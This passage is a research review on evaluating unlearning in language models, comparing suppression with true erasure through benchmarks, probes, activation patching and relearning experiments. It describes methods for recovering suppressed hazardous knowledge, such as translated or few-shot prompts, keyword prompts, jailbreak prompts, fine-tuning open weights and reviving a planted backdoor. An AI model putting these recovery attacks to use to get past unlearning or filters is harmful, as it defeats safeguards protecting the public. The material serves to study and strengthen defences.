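If the correct answer is "Tarn was born in Oslo", the reply "Tarn was born in Lima" scores 0.8 on word overlap, although it reveals nothing. The reply "Norway's capital" reveals the birthplace but scores 0. Scores based on similarity of meaning have a related fault. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) paired facts about similar events, such as two hurricanes of the same season, and found an average similarity of nearly 0.5 between answers that were factually different. Many experimenters now use a second language model to judge whether an answer reveals the fact.

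A tester with access to the probabilities can also check how likely the correct answer is when the model gives a different one. Most evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while chatbots often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises the reliance on greedy decoding because a user can ask again. If each reply names Oslo with probability $p$, then $k$ replies name it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At 5 percent per reply, the chance that Oslo appears in 50 replies is 92 percent. But a model that was never taught the fact and guessed evenly among twelve cities would name Oslo at least once in 50 replies 99 percent of the time. The user learns something only if Oslo comes up more often than the other cities or if the user has another way to check the answer.

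Multiple-choice questions, as in WMDP, avoid the problem of wording, and the score expected from random guessing is known. They test whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing it.

Testers also vary the form of the question:

| Form | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which city is Tarn's birthplace?" | The block may depend on the wording used in training |
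| Reverse question | "Which of these people was born in Oslo?" | It starts from the answer instead of the name |
| Indirect question | "On which fjord does Tarn's birth city lie?" | The model needs the fact as a step towards another answer |
| Translation | The same question in Hindi | The developer may have trained the block only in English |
| Few-shot prompt | Five solved questions on another subject, then the question about Tarn | The examples encourage the model to give an answer |
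| Worst case | All of these, plus role-play and other tricks | A single successful prompt is enough for an attacker |

Worst-case scoring can change the result completely. Suppose a tester has $N$ facts and a set of prompts $Q_i$ for each, and let $c(q)$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $q$ reveals the fact and 0 if it does not. The worst-case score is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{q \in Q_i} c(q).$$

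Suppose a model is tested with 45 prompts per fact and reveals each fact under exactly one of them. It leaks in 2 percent of its answers, but its worst-case score is 100 percent. Lucky guesses also inflate the worst-case score, and the effect grows as the tester adds prompts.

In a good suppression test, the tester therefore asks questions in forms the developer did not train on and in the languages users speak, and samples several answers to each. The tester counts refusals and nonsense separately from wrong answers, and gives the same prompts to a model never trained on the facts, or at least uses questions with a known guessing rate. The tester also asks about retained facts in nearly the same words, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything that sounds similar. If the provider relies on filters, the tester has to examine the whole system and state how many attempts an attacker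 gets.

### How well suppression has held

Simple rewording defeated several early methods. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that it could raise accuracy on forgotten material more than tenfold. They tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to the original on harmless text. They rephrased and translated the WMDP questions, and in some tests placed five solved questions from another subject before them. The table gives the most effective prompt for four of their models, with accuracy in percent.

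| Model and subject | Before unlearning | After, direct question | After, best prompt | When it answered: direct | When it answered: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 (five-shot) | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) | 39.1 | 32.1 |

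Both tenfold rises came from translation, and both started from very low scores. A model that scores 3 percent, when blind guessing would score 25 percent, is mostly failing to answer. Dividing the first model's overall accuracy by its accuracy when it answered shows that it answered about 5 percent of all the questions in English and 77 percent in Hindi, so translation raised its score mainly by getting it to answer. It was already right on 59 percent of the few English questions it answered, though those may have been easy.

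The last two columns therefore count against LLMU more than the tenfold rise does. RMU did better, staying fairly close to guessing on WMDP even with the best prompt. It did less well when Doshi and Stickland used it to suppress biology in general. Putting five solved law questions in the prompt raised the Llama model's accuracy from 13.6 to 37.6 percent. Doshi and Stickland had also selected models that scored below 20 percent on direct questions, which favours models that do not answer over models that guess.

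In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (September 2025), Zhang, Qian and colleagues recovered answers without translation or solved examples. They deleted one token of a question at a time and measured how much the log probability of the original model's answer fell. They treated the tokens whose deletion caused the largest drops as keywords. They then asked the unlearned model the same question with a short instruction to focus on some of those keywords.

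Averaged over six unlearning methods, this brought back 51 percent of the forgotten answers about news articles, 31 percent about the Harry Potter books and 54 percent on the WMDP biology questions. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question brought back 34, 15 and 31 percent, respectively. The WMDP figure is the least convincing because Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried several sets of keywords per question, and someone guessing among four options would be right at least once in three tries 58 percent of the time. They also don't report results for a model that was never taught the material. Chance explains less of the result for news, where the model had to produce details such as the size of a pay rise. But recovery on news varied widely by unlearning method, from under 10 percent for RMU to 83 percent for a method that subtracts weight changes learned from the forget set.

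*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) measures how much knowledge persists in other languages once a model no longer gives it in one language, with zero meaning that nothing persisted. For NPO, the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 for languages left out of the unlearning data and from 0.07 to 0.44 for other languages included in it.

Shao and colleagues included a retrained model for reference, which such studies often lack. They taught a Llama model facts about recent events in ten languages, made it unlearn them in one language at a time, and then questioned it in all ten. With NPO, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.77 to 0.08 in the language of unlearning and to 0.11 in the other nine, compared with 0.21 for the retrained model. On average, all six methods they tested scored below the retrained model, both in the language of unlearning and in the others. Rewording the questions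 changed the scores by less than four percentage points.

Forgetting weakened across languages, but on average the remaining score was no higher than guessing would produce. Some pairs of languages were much worse. With one method, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.01 in Bengali. Part of the apparent success was general damage, because NPO also cut the score on retained facts in the other nine languages from 0.76 to 0.39.

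### Whether better suppression would answer the critics

A defender of the second view can reply that these failures come from weak suppression. If a developer trains a block on one phrasing in one language, other phrasings will probably get past it.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made small language models forget facts about real events, starting with the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. They wrote direct, reverse and indirect questions about each fact, with 15 variants of each. When they trained only on direct questions, the unlearning method NPO left 16 percent of the facts accessible to direct questions and 96 percent accessible in the worst case. The worst case fell to 12 percent when they kept NPO the same but added reverse questions and a wider range of retained facts to the training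 data.

When trained on direct questions, RMU left 4 percent of the facts accessible to direct questions and 100 percent accessible in the worst case. Better training data did not lower the worst-case figure. The capitalised word "Challenger" triggered RMU's block in any context, but the same word in lower case did not.

Peleg and colleagues also built JensUn++, a method that trains a model to refuse fluently even after it has begun the correct answer. They used it to remove four topics in turn from a Llama model with three billion weights. The share of facts accessible in the worst case fell from 95 to 3 percent, and unseen prompts in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks did not raise it. Across all the methods and models in this experiment, such prompts added at most two percentage points. Average accuracy on retained questions fell from 53.2 to 51.6 percent, but on the facts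 closest to the forgotten ones it fell from 44.0 to 38.7 percent. Better methods also seem to help unlearning carry over to other languages. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), a method designed for multilingual unlearning came first in 72 of 84 comparisons on languages left out of its training.

The reply is therefore largely right about ordinary users. Much of the leakage in earlier studies came from narrow training data and crude methods. Newer work has removed most of that leakage, at least for small models and a hundred facts.

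The test by Peleg and colleagues is less convincing about determined attackers, because it used a prepared list of tricks, whereas an attacker can adjust each prompt based on the last answer. A finite test can also miss rare failures. Finding no leaks in 300 independent prompts is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a leak rate of 1 percent, and at that rate 500 prompts would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one leak. An attacker may do far better with a kind of prompt that the testers did not think of.

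The provider of a hosted model can limit the number of attempts to retrieve the information, watch for suspicious ones and repair the filter after a leak. These defences depend on controlling access to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and train the model further. Further training is also a risk for a hosted model if its provider lets customers fine-tune it.

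## Third view: the information must be unrecoverable

On the third view, a model has forgotten Mirela Tarn's birth city only if nobody can recover Oslo from it, even by changing the model. The model with a block in its last layer fails this standard, even if the block works against every prompt.

The main reason to require that information be unrecoverable is that people who hold a model's weights can do more than ask it questions. They can train it further, read its activations or edit its weights, and nobody can limit how many times they try. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers have to test open models under such changes to assess the risks fully. It identifies only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning done before release. This lack of published results matters most for dangerous knowledge,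 since the best open models trail closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench* (2026).

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how much access to the weights can change the result. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, until its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 percent to 0. Accuracy stayed at 0.03 percent or below when they reworded the inputs, added a jailbreak prompt, gave five examples from the forget set or compressed the weights to four bits each. Further training on the forget set raised it to 78.2 percent. However, the prompts were unlikely to restore accuracy because this model had lost its other abilities too.

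Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, offer a cleaner demonstration with image classifiers. They added poisoned training images to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer when a picture contains a trigger. An edit to one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent, but one to ten steps of further training restored the backdoor. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images was enough. The trigger's success rate stayed near zero when a model that had never had the backdoor was given the same step, so the poisoned images alone do not explain the return.

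### Reversibility and collateral damage

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether further training can undo it and whether the model lost other abilities along the way. Write $E(\theta, T)$ for the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on a test $T$. The original model has weights $\theta_0$, the unlearned model $\theta_u$, and the unlearned model after brief further training $\theta_{\text{rel}}$. The losses of accuracy relative to the original are

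$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}}(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_{\text{rel}}, T).$$

This gives four regimes, where $T_f$ denotes tests of the forgotten material and $T_r$ denotes tests of the retained material. "Catastrophic" means that the model lost both.

| Regime | Retained material after unlearning | Forgotten material after relearning |
|---|---|---|
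| Reversible, catastrophic | $\Delta_u(T_r) \gg 0$ | $\Delta_{\text{rel}}(T_f) \approx 0$ |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | $\Delta_u(T_r) \approx 0$ | $\Delta_{\text{rel}}(T_f) \approx 0$ |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | $\Delta_u(T_r) \gg 0$ | $\Delta_{\text{rel}}(T_f) \gg 0$ |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | $\Delta_u(T_r) \approx 0$ | $\Delta_{\text{rel}}(T_f) \gg 0$ |

Only the last regime would satisfy a defender of this view. Xu and colleagues set no cut-offs for "about zero" and "far above zero". They think the cut-offs depend on the method and the task.

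Their main experiments removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, and mathematics problems from Qwen-2.5-7B. They repeated some experiments on five other Llama and Qwen models with three to fourteen billion weights. The six main methods were gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with each of two kinds of retain term, NPO with and without a retain term, and training on random labels. They later added four more methods, including RMU. Each model received either one removal request or up to 100 in a row. For relearning, they trained on the forget set, retained data or unrelated text, in an amount no larger than the forget set.

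The table shows Yi-6B's percentage accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. WAGLE restricts the updates to the most influential weights and is combined here with gradient difference.

| Method, requests, learning rate | Relearned on | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100, $3\times10^{-6}$ | Forget set | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
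| Random labels, 100, $5\times10^{-6}$ | Forget set | 78.9 → 0.1 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 0.4 → 65.3 |
| NPO, 100, $3\times10^{-5}$ | Forget set | 78.9 → 37.8 → 57.0 | 65.5 → 37.9 → 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent, 100, $3\times10^{-5}$ | Forget set | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| WAGLE, 50, $2\times10^{-5}$ | Retained data, half the amount | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |
| WAGLE, 50, $4\times10^{-5}$ | Unrelated data, full amount | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

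The random-label model looked completely ruined, but relearning restored nearly everything. Gradient ascent at ten times the lowest learning rate did lasting damage, but to all of the model's abilities. Whether the damage lasted also depended on the number of unlearning requests. On Qwen-2.5-7B, gradient ascent cut the score on a test of school mathematics from 80.1 percent to 0. Relearning brought the score back to 77.8 percent after six requests, but it stayed at 0 after 100 requests at the same learning rate.

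RMU was more selective. At its lowest learning rate, accuracy after unlearning was 48.9 percent on the forget set and 58.6 percent on the retain set. Relearning raised these to 79.8 and 64.6 percent, which roughly fits the reversible, non-catastrophic regime.

Recovery also depended on the training data. In the Yi-6B model that had fallen to 0 percent, training on a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3 percent. The same amount of retained or unrelated data had almost no effect, but the full amount raised accuracy to 75.9 and 65.7 percent, respectively. Some of this recovery may reflect a return of general ability with prose and code rather than memory of the particular documents. Xu and colleagues did not give a retrained reference the same training, which would have helped to separate the two.

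### What changed inside the models

Xu and colleagues asked whether they could tell reversible from irreversible collapse by examining a model's internals before any relearning. They used centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that Yong and colleagues applied to image classifiers, along with other measures. One compares the main direction in which a layer's activations vary before and after unlearning. Another, Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each weight.

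Their summary measure is the mean PCA distance. For each layer, they find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far the average activation has moved along each. With $d_{i,1}$ and $d_{i,2}$ for these movements in layer $i$ and $L$ for the number of layers, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{d_{i,1}^2 + d_{i,2}^2}.$$

After 100 requests of gradient ascent at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the distance on Yi-6B was 11.5, and relearning reduced it to 1.4. At $3\times10^{-5}$, the distance was 133, and relearning reduced it only to 105. Accuracy had collapsed in both cases, so the distance revealed a difference that the accuracy scores did not. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to where the model changes. A small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its lower layers usable, whereas large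 changes in many layers compound one another.

The distance is less useful for recognising targeted erasure. The Yi-6B model that recovered from 0 percent had a distance of 31.7 before recovery. The two WAGLE models had distances of only 11.8 and 26.0, yet they recovered much less. Either the distance does not track lost information in such cases, or the recovery attempts were too weak.

### The one seemingly irreversible case

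Xu and colleagues place only the WAGLE models near the ideal regime and call their forgetting "seemingly irreversible". This kind of forgetting also appeared in two other models. After training on unrelated data, forget-set accuracy rose only from 48.5 to 53.2 percent in a Qwen model and from 42.6 to 49.8 percent in a Llama model. Before unlearning, it was 78.3 percent in the Qwen model and 76.4 percent in the Llama model.

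None of these tests used any of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore most of the accuracy in the main experiments. The test with half the usual amount of retained data is especially weak. The Yi-6B model that fully recovered on the forget set reached only 11.2 percent accuracy with 30 percent of the usual amount of retained data, and 45.2 percent with 60 percent. With half, its unlearning would probably have looked irreversible too. The tests with unrelated data are harder to dismiss, because a full-sized set of unrelated data had restored the same model to 65.7 percent.

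A relearning test can also damage the model. After six unlearning requests with gradient difference at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, Yi-6B still had 77.0 percent accuracy on the forget set. Training on that set then lowered its accuracy there to 61.6 percent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 37.8 to 7.3 percent. Xu and colleagues list each relearning run under the learning rate used for unlearning, so some of the "irreversible" collapses at this rate may reflect harsh retraining, and gentler retraining might have recovered more.

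### Removing an answer or burying it

A developer can also make a fact hard to find by teaching the model false or irrelevant answers alongside it. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that this adds knowledge instead of removing any. They draw the line using entropy, a measure of uncertainty over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log P(y).$$

They reason that after real removal, the model should be about as uncertain as one trained without the fact. After obfuscation it should be less uncertain, because the probability has only moved from the true answer to a few decoys. A model that was never taught Tarn's birthplace and guesses evenly among twelve cities has an entropy of 2.48. If a developer teaches the model three false birthplaces and it splits its guesses evenly among those and Oslo, the entropy is 1.39. Anyone who can rule out the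 three decoys then has the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested this by making an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget real people described on Wikipedia, two at a time. For obfuscation they used WHP+, which trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to assign equal probability to every option of a multiple-choice question about the target.

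After unlearning with WHP+, the model usually answered open questions wrongly, but it picked the right one of five options 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent before unlearning and 20 percent by chance. Accuracy varied widely across the five pairs of people. It was about chance for two pairs but 71.8 percent for another, well above the original model's 48.7 percent on that pair. DF-MCQ reduced average accuracy to 18.9 percent, with an entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five options. It also made the model refuse 92.7 percent of open questions.

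Yes-or-no questions revealed less about WHP+ because the model answered yes to everything about the target, true or false. The DF-MCQ model normally refused such questions. When Sun and colleagues forced it to choose, it answered yes for 78 percent of the true answers and 58 to 66 percent of the false ones. They attribute remaining preferences to clues such as a name that suggests a nationality. They did not test a model trained without the facts, which their definition calls for and which would show how much such clues explain.

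The distinction between obfuscation and unlearning is useful, but these results do not establish that DF-MCQ removed anything. DF-MCQ directly trains a model to produce the flat probabilities that score well on the multiple-choice test, and a developer can teach a model to refuse without removing the fact. Sun and colleagues did not train the model further or examine its activations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no output score can show whether information was removed, since a model can match any given outputs while a hidden layer still contains all the original model's features. Sun and colleagues themselves see "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning, since enough decoys would eventually make the answers as uncertain as if the model had never learned the fact.

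### Unrecoverable by whom, and with what

Taken literally, the third view is impossible to satisfy, because anyone can train a model to state that Tarn was born in Oslo, even one that never learned it. Ren and colleagues describe a related problem with soft token attacks, which adjust the numbers that represent the input text instead of choosing words. Such an attack can make a model produce text it has never seen, so the information comes from the attack.

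A claim that information is "unrecoverable" therefore needs to state how much data, computation and access a recovery attempt is allowed. Computer security already takes this approach. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines wiping a storage device as making access to its data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

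*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sets such a budget for language models. The attacker gets 50 documents from the forget set, five passes over them and at most 500 training steps. The paper claims only to rank methods at this budget, because a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

A fixed attack budget makes methods comparable, but a real attacker can exceed it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning attacks and cites advice from earlier security research to check whether doubling the number of attack steps raises the success rate. Most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. A developer can address this by testing a range of budgets and reporting at which ones the defence fails.

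The attack also needs a control. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the attacks possible within budget $B$, let $S(a,\theta)$ be how much of the information attack $a$ obtains from a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_n$ be a model never taught the information. One workable version of the standard is

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B} S(a,\theta_u) \;\le\; \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B} S(a,\theta_n) + \epsilon,$$

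where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Yoon and colleagues likewise want recovery tests to include a retrained reference. Unlike their standard, this one sets only an upper limit, so a model that yields less than the control still passes. Nobody can try every possible attack, so a successful test supports a claim of erasure only for the attacks it covers.

### Where the three views part

The control also has to lack the information, not just the listed documents. In the backdoor experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the developer had identified only a tenth of the poisoned images. Retraining without that tenth left the trigger working 76 to 100 percent of the time, because the other poisoned images were still in the training data. The retrained model fully meets the standard of deleting the listed data, but it fails under both other views.

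Filters, by contrast, can block retrieval without erasing the information. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) describes a method that suppresses information while the model is running, and acknowledges that the data's influence may remain in the unchanged weights and that an attacker could expose it. A badly damaged model may not reveal the information to anyone, but only because it has become useless.

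| Case | Must match a retrained model | Must not produce the answer | Must make the answer unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Fails: the model has not changed | Passes if the filter holds | Fails for anyone with the weights |
| Fine-tuned model that blocks the answer | Fails, unless the comparison covers only answers and they match | Passes if the block holds for all wordings | Fails if training or inspection recovers the answer |
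| Retrained model that infers the fact from remaining data | Passes | Fails if it states the fact | Fails |
| Model wrecked beyond recovery | Fails | Passes on secrecy, fails as a product | Passes on secrecy within the tested budget, fails as a product |

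## Can any test tell hidden knowledge from absent knowledge?

When a model fails to name Mirela Tarn's birth city, someone with access to its weights can search its internals for the answer. The main tools for this are linear probes, the logit lens, activation patching and feature steering. All of them can find traces of a fact the model no longer states. But a tool's results are evidence about forgetting only if they differ between a model that hides the fact and one that never learned it.

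### How the tools work

To train a linear probe for birth cities, a researcher gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "Mirela Tarn was born in the city of" for many people, and records the activations $h$ at the last word in one layer. The probe has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each city $c$, and gives that city the probability

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'} \cdot h + b_{c'}}}.$$

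Training adjusts only the probe, so the model stays as it was.

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, so it needs controls. GPT-2's activations consist of 768 numbers per token, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any assignment of cities to 48 people, including a random one. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on people left out of its training. Even then, a name might hint at a nationality, which could help the probe predict the city. To measure the effect of such hints, the researcher trains a second probe the same way on a model that never learned the facts. Only accuracy above the second probe's suggests that the first model retains information from the deleted data.

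The logit lens needs no training. It takes the final step that turns the top layer's activations into probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer $l$:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_l)\,W_U\big).$$

Here $\text{LN}$ rescales the activations, $W_U$ converts them into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) used the lens on models trained to reply "forgot" when a prompt marks the answer as off limits. They marked "Paris" and asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The lens gave "Paris" in the middle layers and "forgot" only in the last one. It also gave "Paris" when the marked word was "Japan". In that case the model could not have copied the answer from the prompt, as it might have in the first test, so the answer had to come from its weights.

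Activation patching tests whether a model can use the information in a set of activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy activations into the original model, which has learned the fact being tested. They first record the log probability this model gives to the correct answer. Next they run a model retrained without the fact on the same text, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. The log probability falls by $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ because the copied activations lack the fact. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations and get a fall of $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$.

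The erasure ratio for the layer is $\Delta_{\text{unl}}/\Delta_{\text{ret}}$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If activations from the never-taught model lower the log probability of Oslo by 3.0 and those from the unlearned model lower it by 0.6, the ratio is 0.2. The original model's upper layers can still recover most of the information they use from the unlearned model's activations. The overall score averages these ratios and gives more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$.

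Feature steering alters activations while the model runs. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used it on image classifiers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and can convert the list back. They then chose the 20 or 40 features that best marked the forgotten class. If such a feature has the value $f_o$ in the original model and $f_u$ in the unlearned one, they replaced $f_u$ with

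$$f_u + \alpha\,(f_o - f_u), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

If the unlearned model then recognised the class again, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed its knowledge of the class. An $\alpha$ of 1 would copy the original value. With an $\alpha$ of 10, a feature that had fallen from 5 to 1 rises to 41, about eight times its original strength.

### Models with known contents

Researchers can check such tools on models whose training history is known. Lee and colleagues trained 30 small Llama models on data that included a forget set from TOFU and 30 on data without it. They measured how well each test separated the two groups using AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the test cannot separate the groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Patching reached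 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927, but centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure used in several earlier experiments, reached only 0.648. Patching and the logit lens can therefore tell present from absent knowledge, but the experiment does not show whether they recognise hidden knowledge, because none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning.

Kaleem added the missing case in an experiment with the 156 invented people and twelve birth cities described earlier. The models were meant to forget 48 of these people and remember 60, and no model ever learned about the other 48. Kaleem built three kinds of reference model, called anchors, from GPT-2 and from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and about 600 million weights. The present anchor learned the facts and kept them. The absent anchor had the same training, but without any sentence about the 48 people to forget. The suppressed anchors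 learned the facts and then went through NPO with their lower layers frozen, so only the last layer or roughly the top quarter of the layers could change.

Freezing the lower layers guarantees that they still carry whatever they carried about Tarn's city before unlearning, because a layer's activations depend only on the text and on the weights up to that layer. The top layer could have stored some of the facts itself, and freezing the lower layers doesn't preserve those. But in the middle layers, the logit lens favoured the right cities far more than it did in the never-taught model, so the lower layers carried most of the facts.

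Unlearning usually causes more damage the longer it runs, so comparing models at arbitrary stopping points would confuse forgetting with damage. Kaleem therefore took each model at the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions. Accuracy on the forgotten people had to be at most 15 percent, and accuracy on the remembered people had to be at least 80 percent of its earlier level. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary sentences, could rise by at most 20 percent.

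Few full-model methods managed this. Gradient difference failed on both GPT-2 and Qwen3. RMU failed on GPT-2 and barely qualified on Qwen3. NPO qualified in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, it qualified in all three runs, but only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 35 percent.

Kaleem gave each of the 48 people a score on each test and computed the AUROC against the never-taught model. The AUROCs for two other never-taught models, trained with different random seeds, mostly fell between 0.44 and 0.56, which shows how much the result varies by chance. For the relearning test, Kaleem trained a model on the correct cities of half the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half, compared with training on people it had never learned about.

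| Test | Suppressed, GPT-2 | Suppressed, Qwen3 | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log probability of the answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

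Accuracy barely separated the suppressed anchors from the never-taught model (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55). This was almost certain in advance, because Kaleem had stopped each run when accuracy on the same questions was low. Paraphrased questions were a fairer test but did little better (0.51 to 0.58). The probe, the lens and relearning all detected the hidden facts.

### The split verdict on NPO and RMU

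To put different tests on one scale, Kaleem also computed a normalised position. If $\bar d(M)$ is a model's average score on a test, its position is

$$\text{pos}(M) = \frac{\bar d(M) - \bar d(M_{\text{absent}})}{\bar d(M_{\text{present}}) - \bar d(M_{\text{absent}})}.$$

Suppose a probe finds the right city for 10 percent of people in the never-taught model, 90 percent in the present model and 18 percent in an unlearned one. On a scale where the never-taught model is 0 and the present model is 1, the unlearned model's position is $(18-10)/(90-10) = 0.1$, close to absent. Suppose that in a relearning test the never-taught model gains 2 percentage points, the present model 6 and the unlearned model 14. The unlearned model's position is then $(14-2)/(6-2) = 3$, beyond the present model. If the present model had gained 4 points instead of 6, the position would have been 6. The scale becomes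 unstable when the present and never-taught models score nearly the same. This can easily happen with relearning, because the present model already answers most questions correctly and has little to gain.

On Qwen3, linear probes three quarters of the way through the model's layers gave scores of 0.01 to 0.11 for NPO and 0.00 for RMU, compared with 0.78 to 1.00 for the suppressed anchors. These scores indicate that the facts are gone, but the relearning scores, 0.70 to 0.84 for NPO and 3.2 for RMU, indicate that they remain. Kaleem concludes that both methods removed what a linear probe can read but left whatever makes relearning fast.

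The evidence for this split is much better for RMU than for NPO. RMU scored 0.50 on the last-layer probe and 0.82 on relearning. For NPO on Qwen3, the two tests gave almost the same AUROC ranges, 0.57 to 0.62 and 0.58 to 0.61, and they disagree mainly after the scores are normalised. With 48 people per model, comparing two models that did not differ could give an AUROC anywhere between roughly 0.38 and 0.62 by chance. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so we don't know how much results for such models vary by chance. The NPO runs on GPT-2 lean the same way, at 0.61 and 0.69, but there are only two.

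The study used only two small models and single-token facts. Larger models may store natural knowledge differently, and an unlearning method could hide a fact in a way that frozen lower layers do not reproduce.

The anchors also showed that an earlier test was bad. An earlier, unpublished version of the study judged unlearning by drift, the distance that activations move relative to their original size. It counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for the forgotten people as for the people no model had learned about. Kaleem applied this rule to LEACE, a method that edits activations so that no linear probe can read a chosen property from them. After LEACE removed the birth cities, probe accuracy was zero at every layer, so linear removal was certain.

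The drift rule nevertheless rejected LEACE in the middle layers of Qwen3 and at every layer of GPT-2, where the ratios were 1.08 to 1.40. Even the never-taught model failed on GPT-2, with ratios of 1.02 to 1.26. In Qwen3's last layer, the rule accepted a suppressed anchor with a ratio of 1.60, although 27 of that model's 28 layers had not changed. How far activations move does not show whether the information in them has changed.

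### What the answer's probability reveals

Every unlearned model in Kaleem's study gave the forgotten answers far less probability than the never-taught model did. This gap, called over-suppression, is measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A drop of 10 nats divides a probability by about 22,000.

The never-taught models gave the correct city an average log probability of −9.0 on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. Guessing evenly among twelve cities would give −2.5. These models probably guess one city confidently and are usually wrong. A tester who assumed they guess evenly would have misjudged them, so the comparison needs a real never-taught model.

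Some of the extra drop in the unlearned models is general damage, which Kaleem separated out using the people no model had learned about. The table gives the average drop, in nats, below the never-taught model.

| Model | People never learned | Further drop for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer only | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 23.7–26.5 |
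| Qwen3, last layer only | 20.6–21.4 | 38.8–39.4 | 59.4–60.8 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found the same tendency in nine small language models from five families. Yang and Yeung taught each model eight invented facts, had it forget four, and compared it with a model retrained on the other four. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the prediction loss on the forgotten facts far above the retrained model's. Models unlearned with these two methods also ended up with predictions about twice as far from the retrained model's as those produced by methods that try to restore the state before learning.

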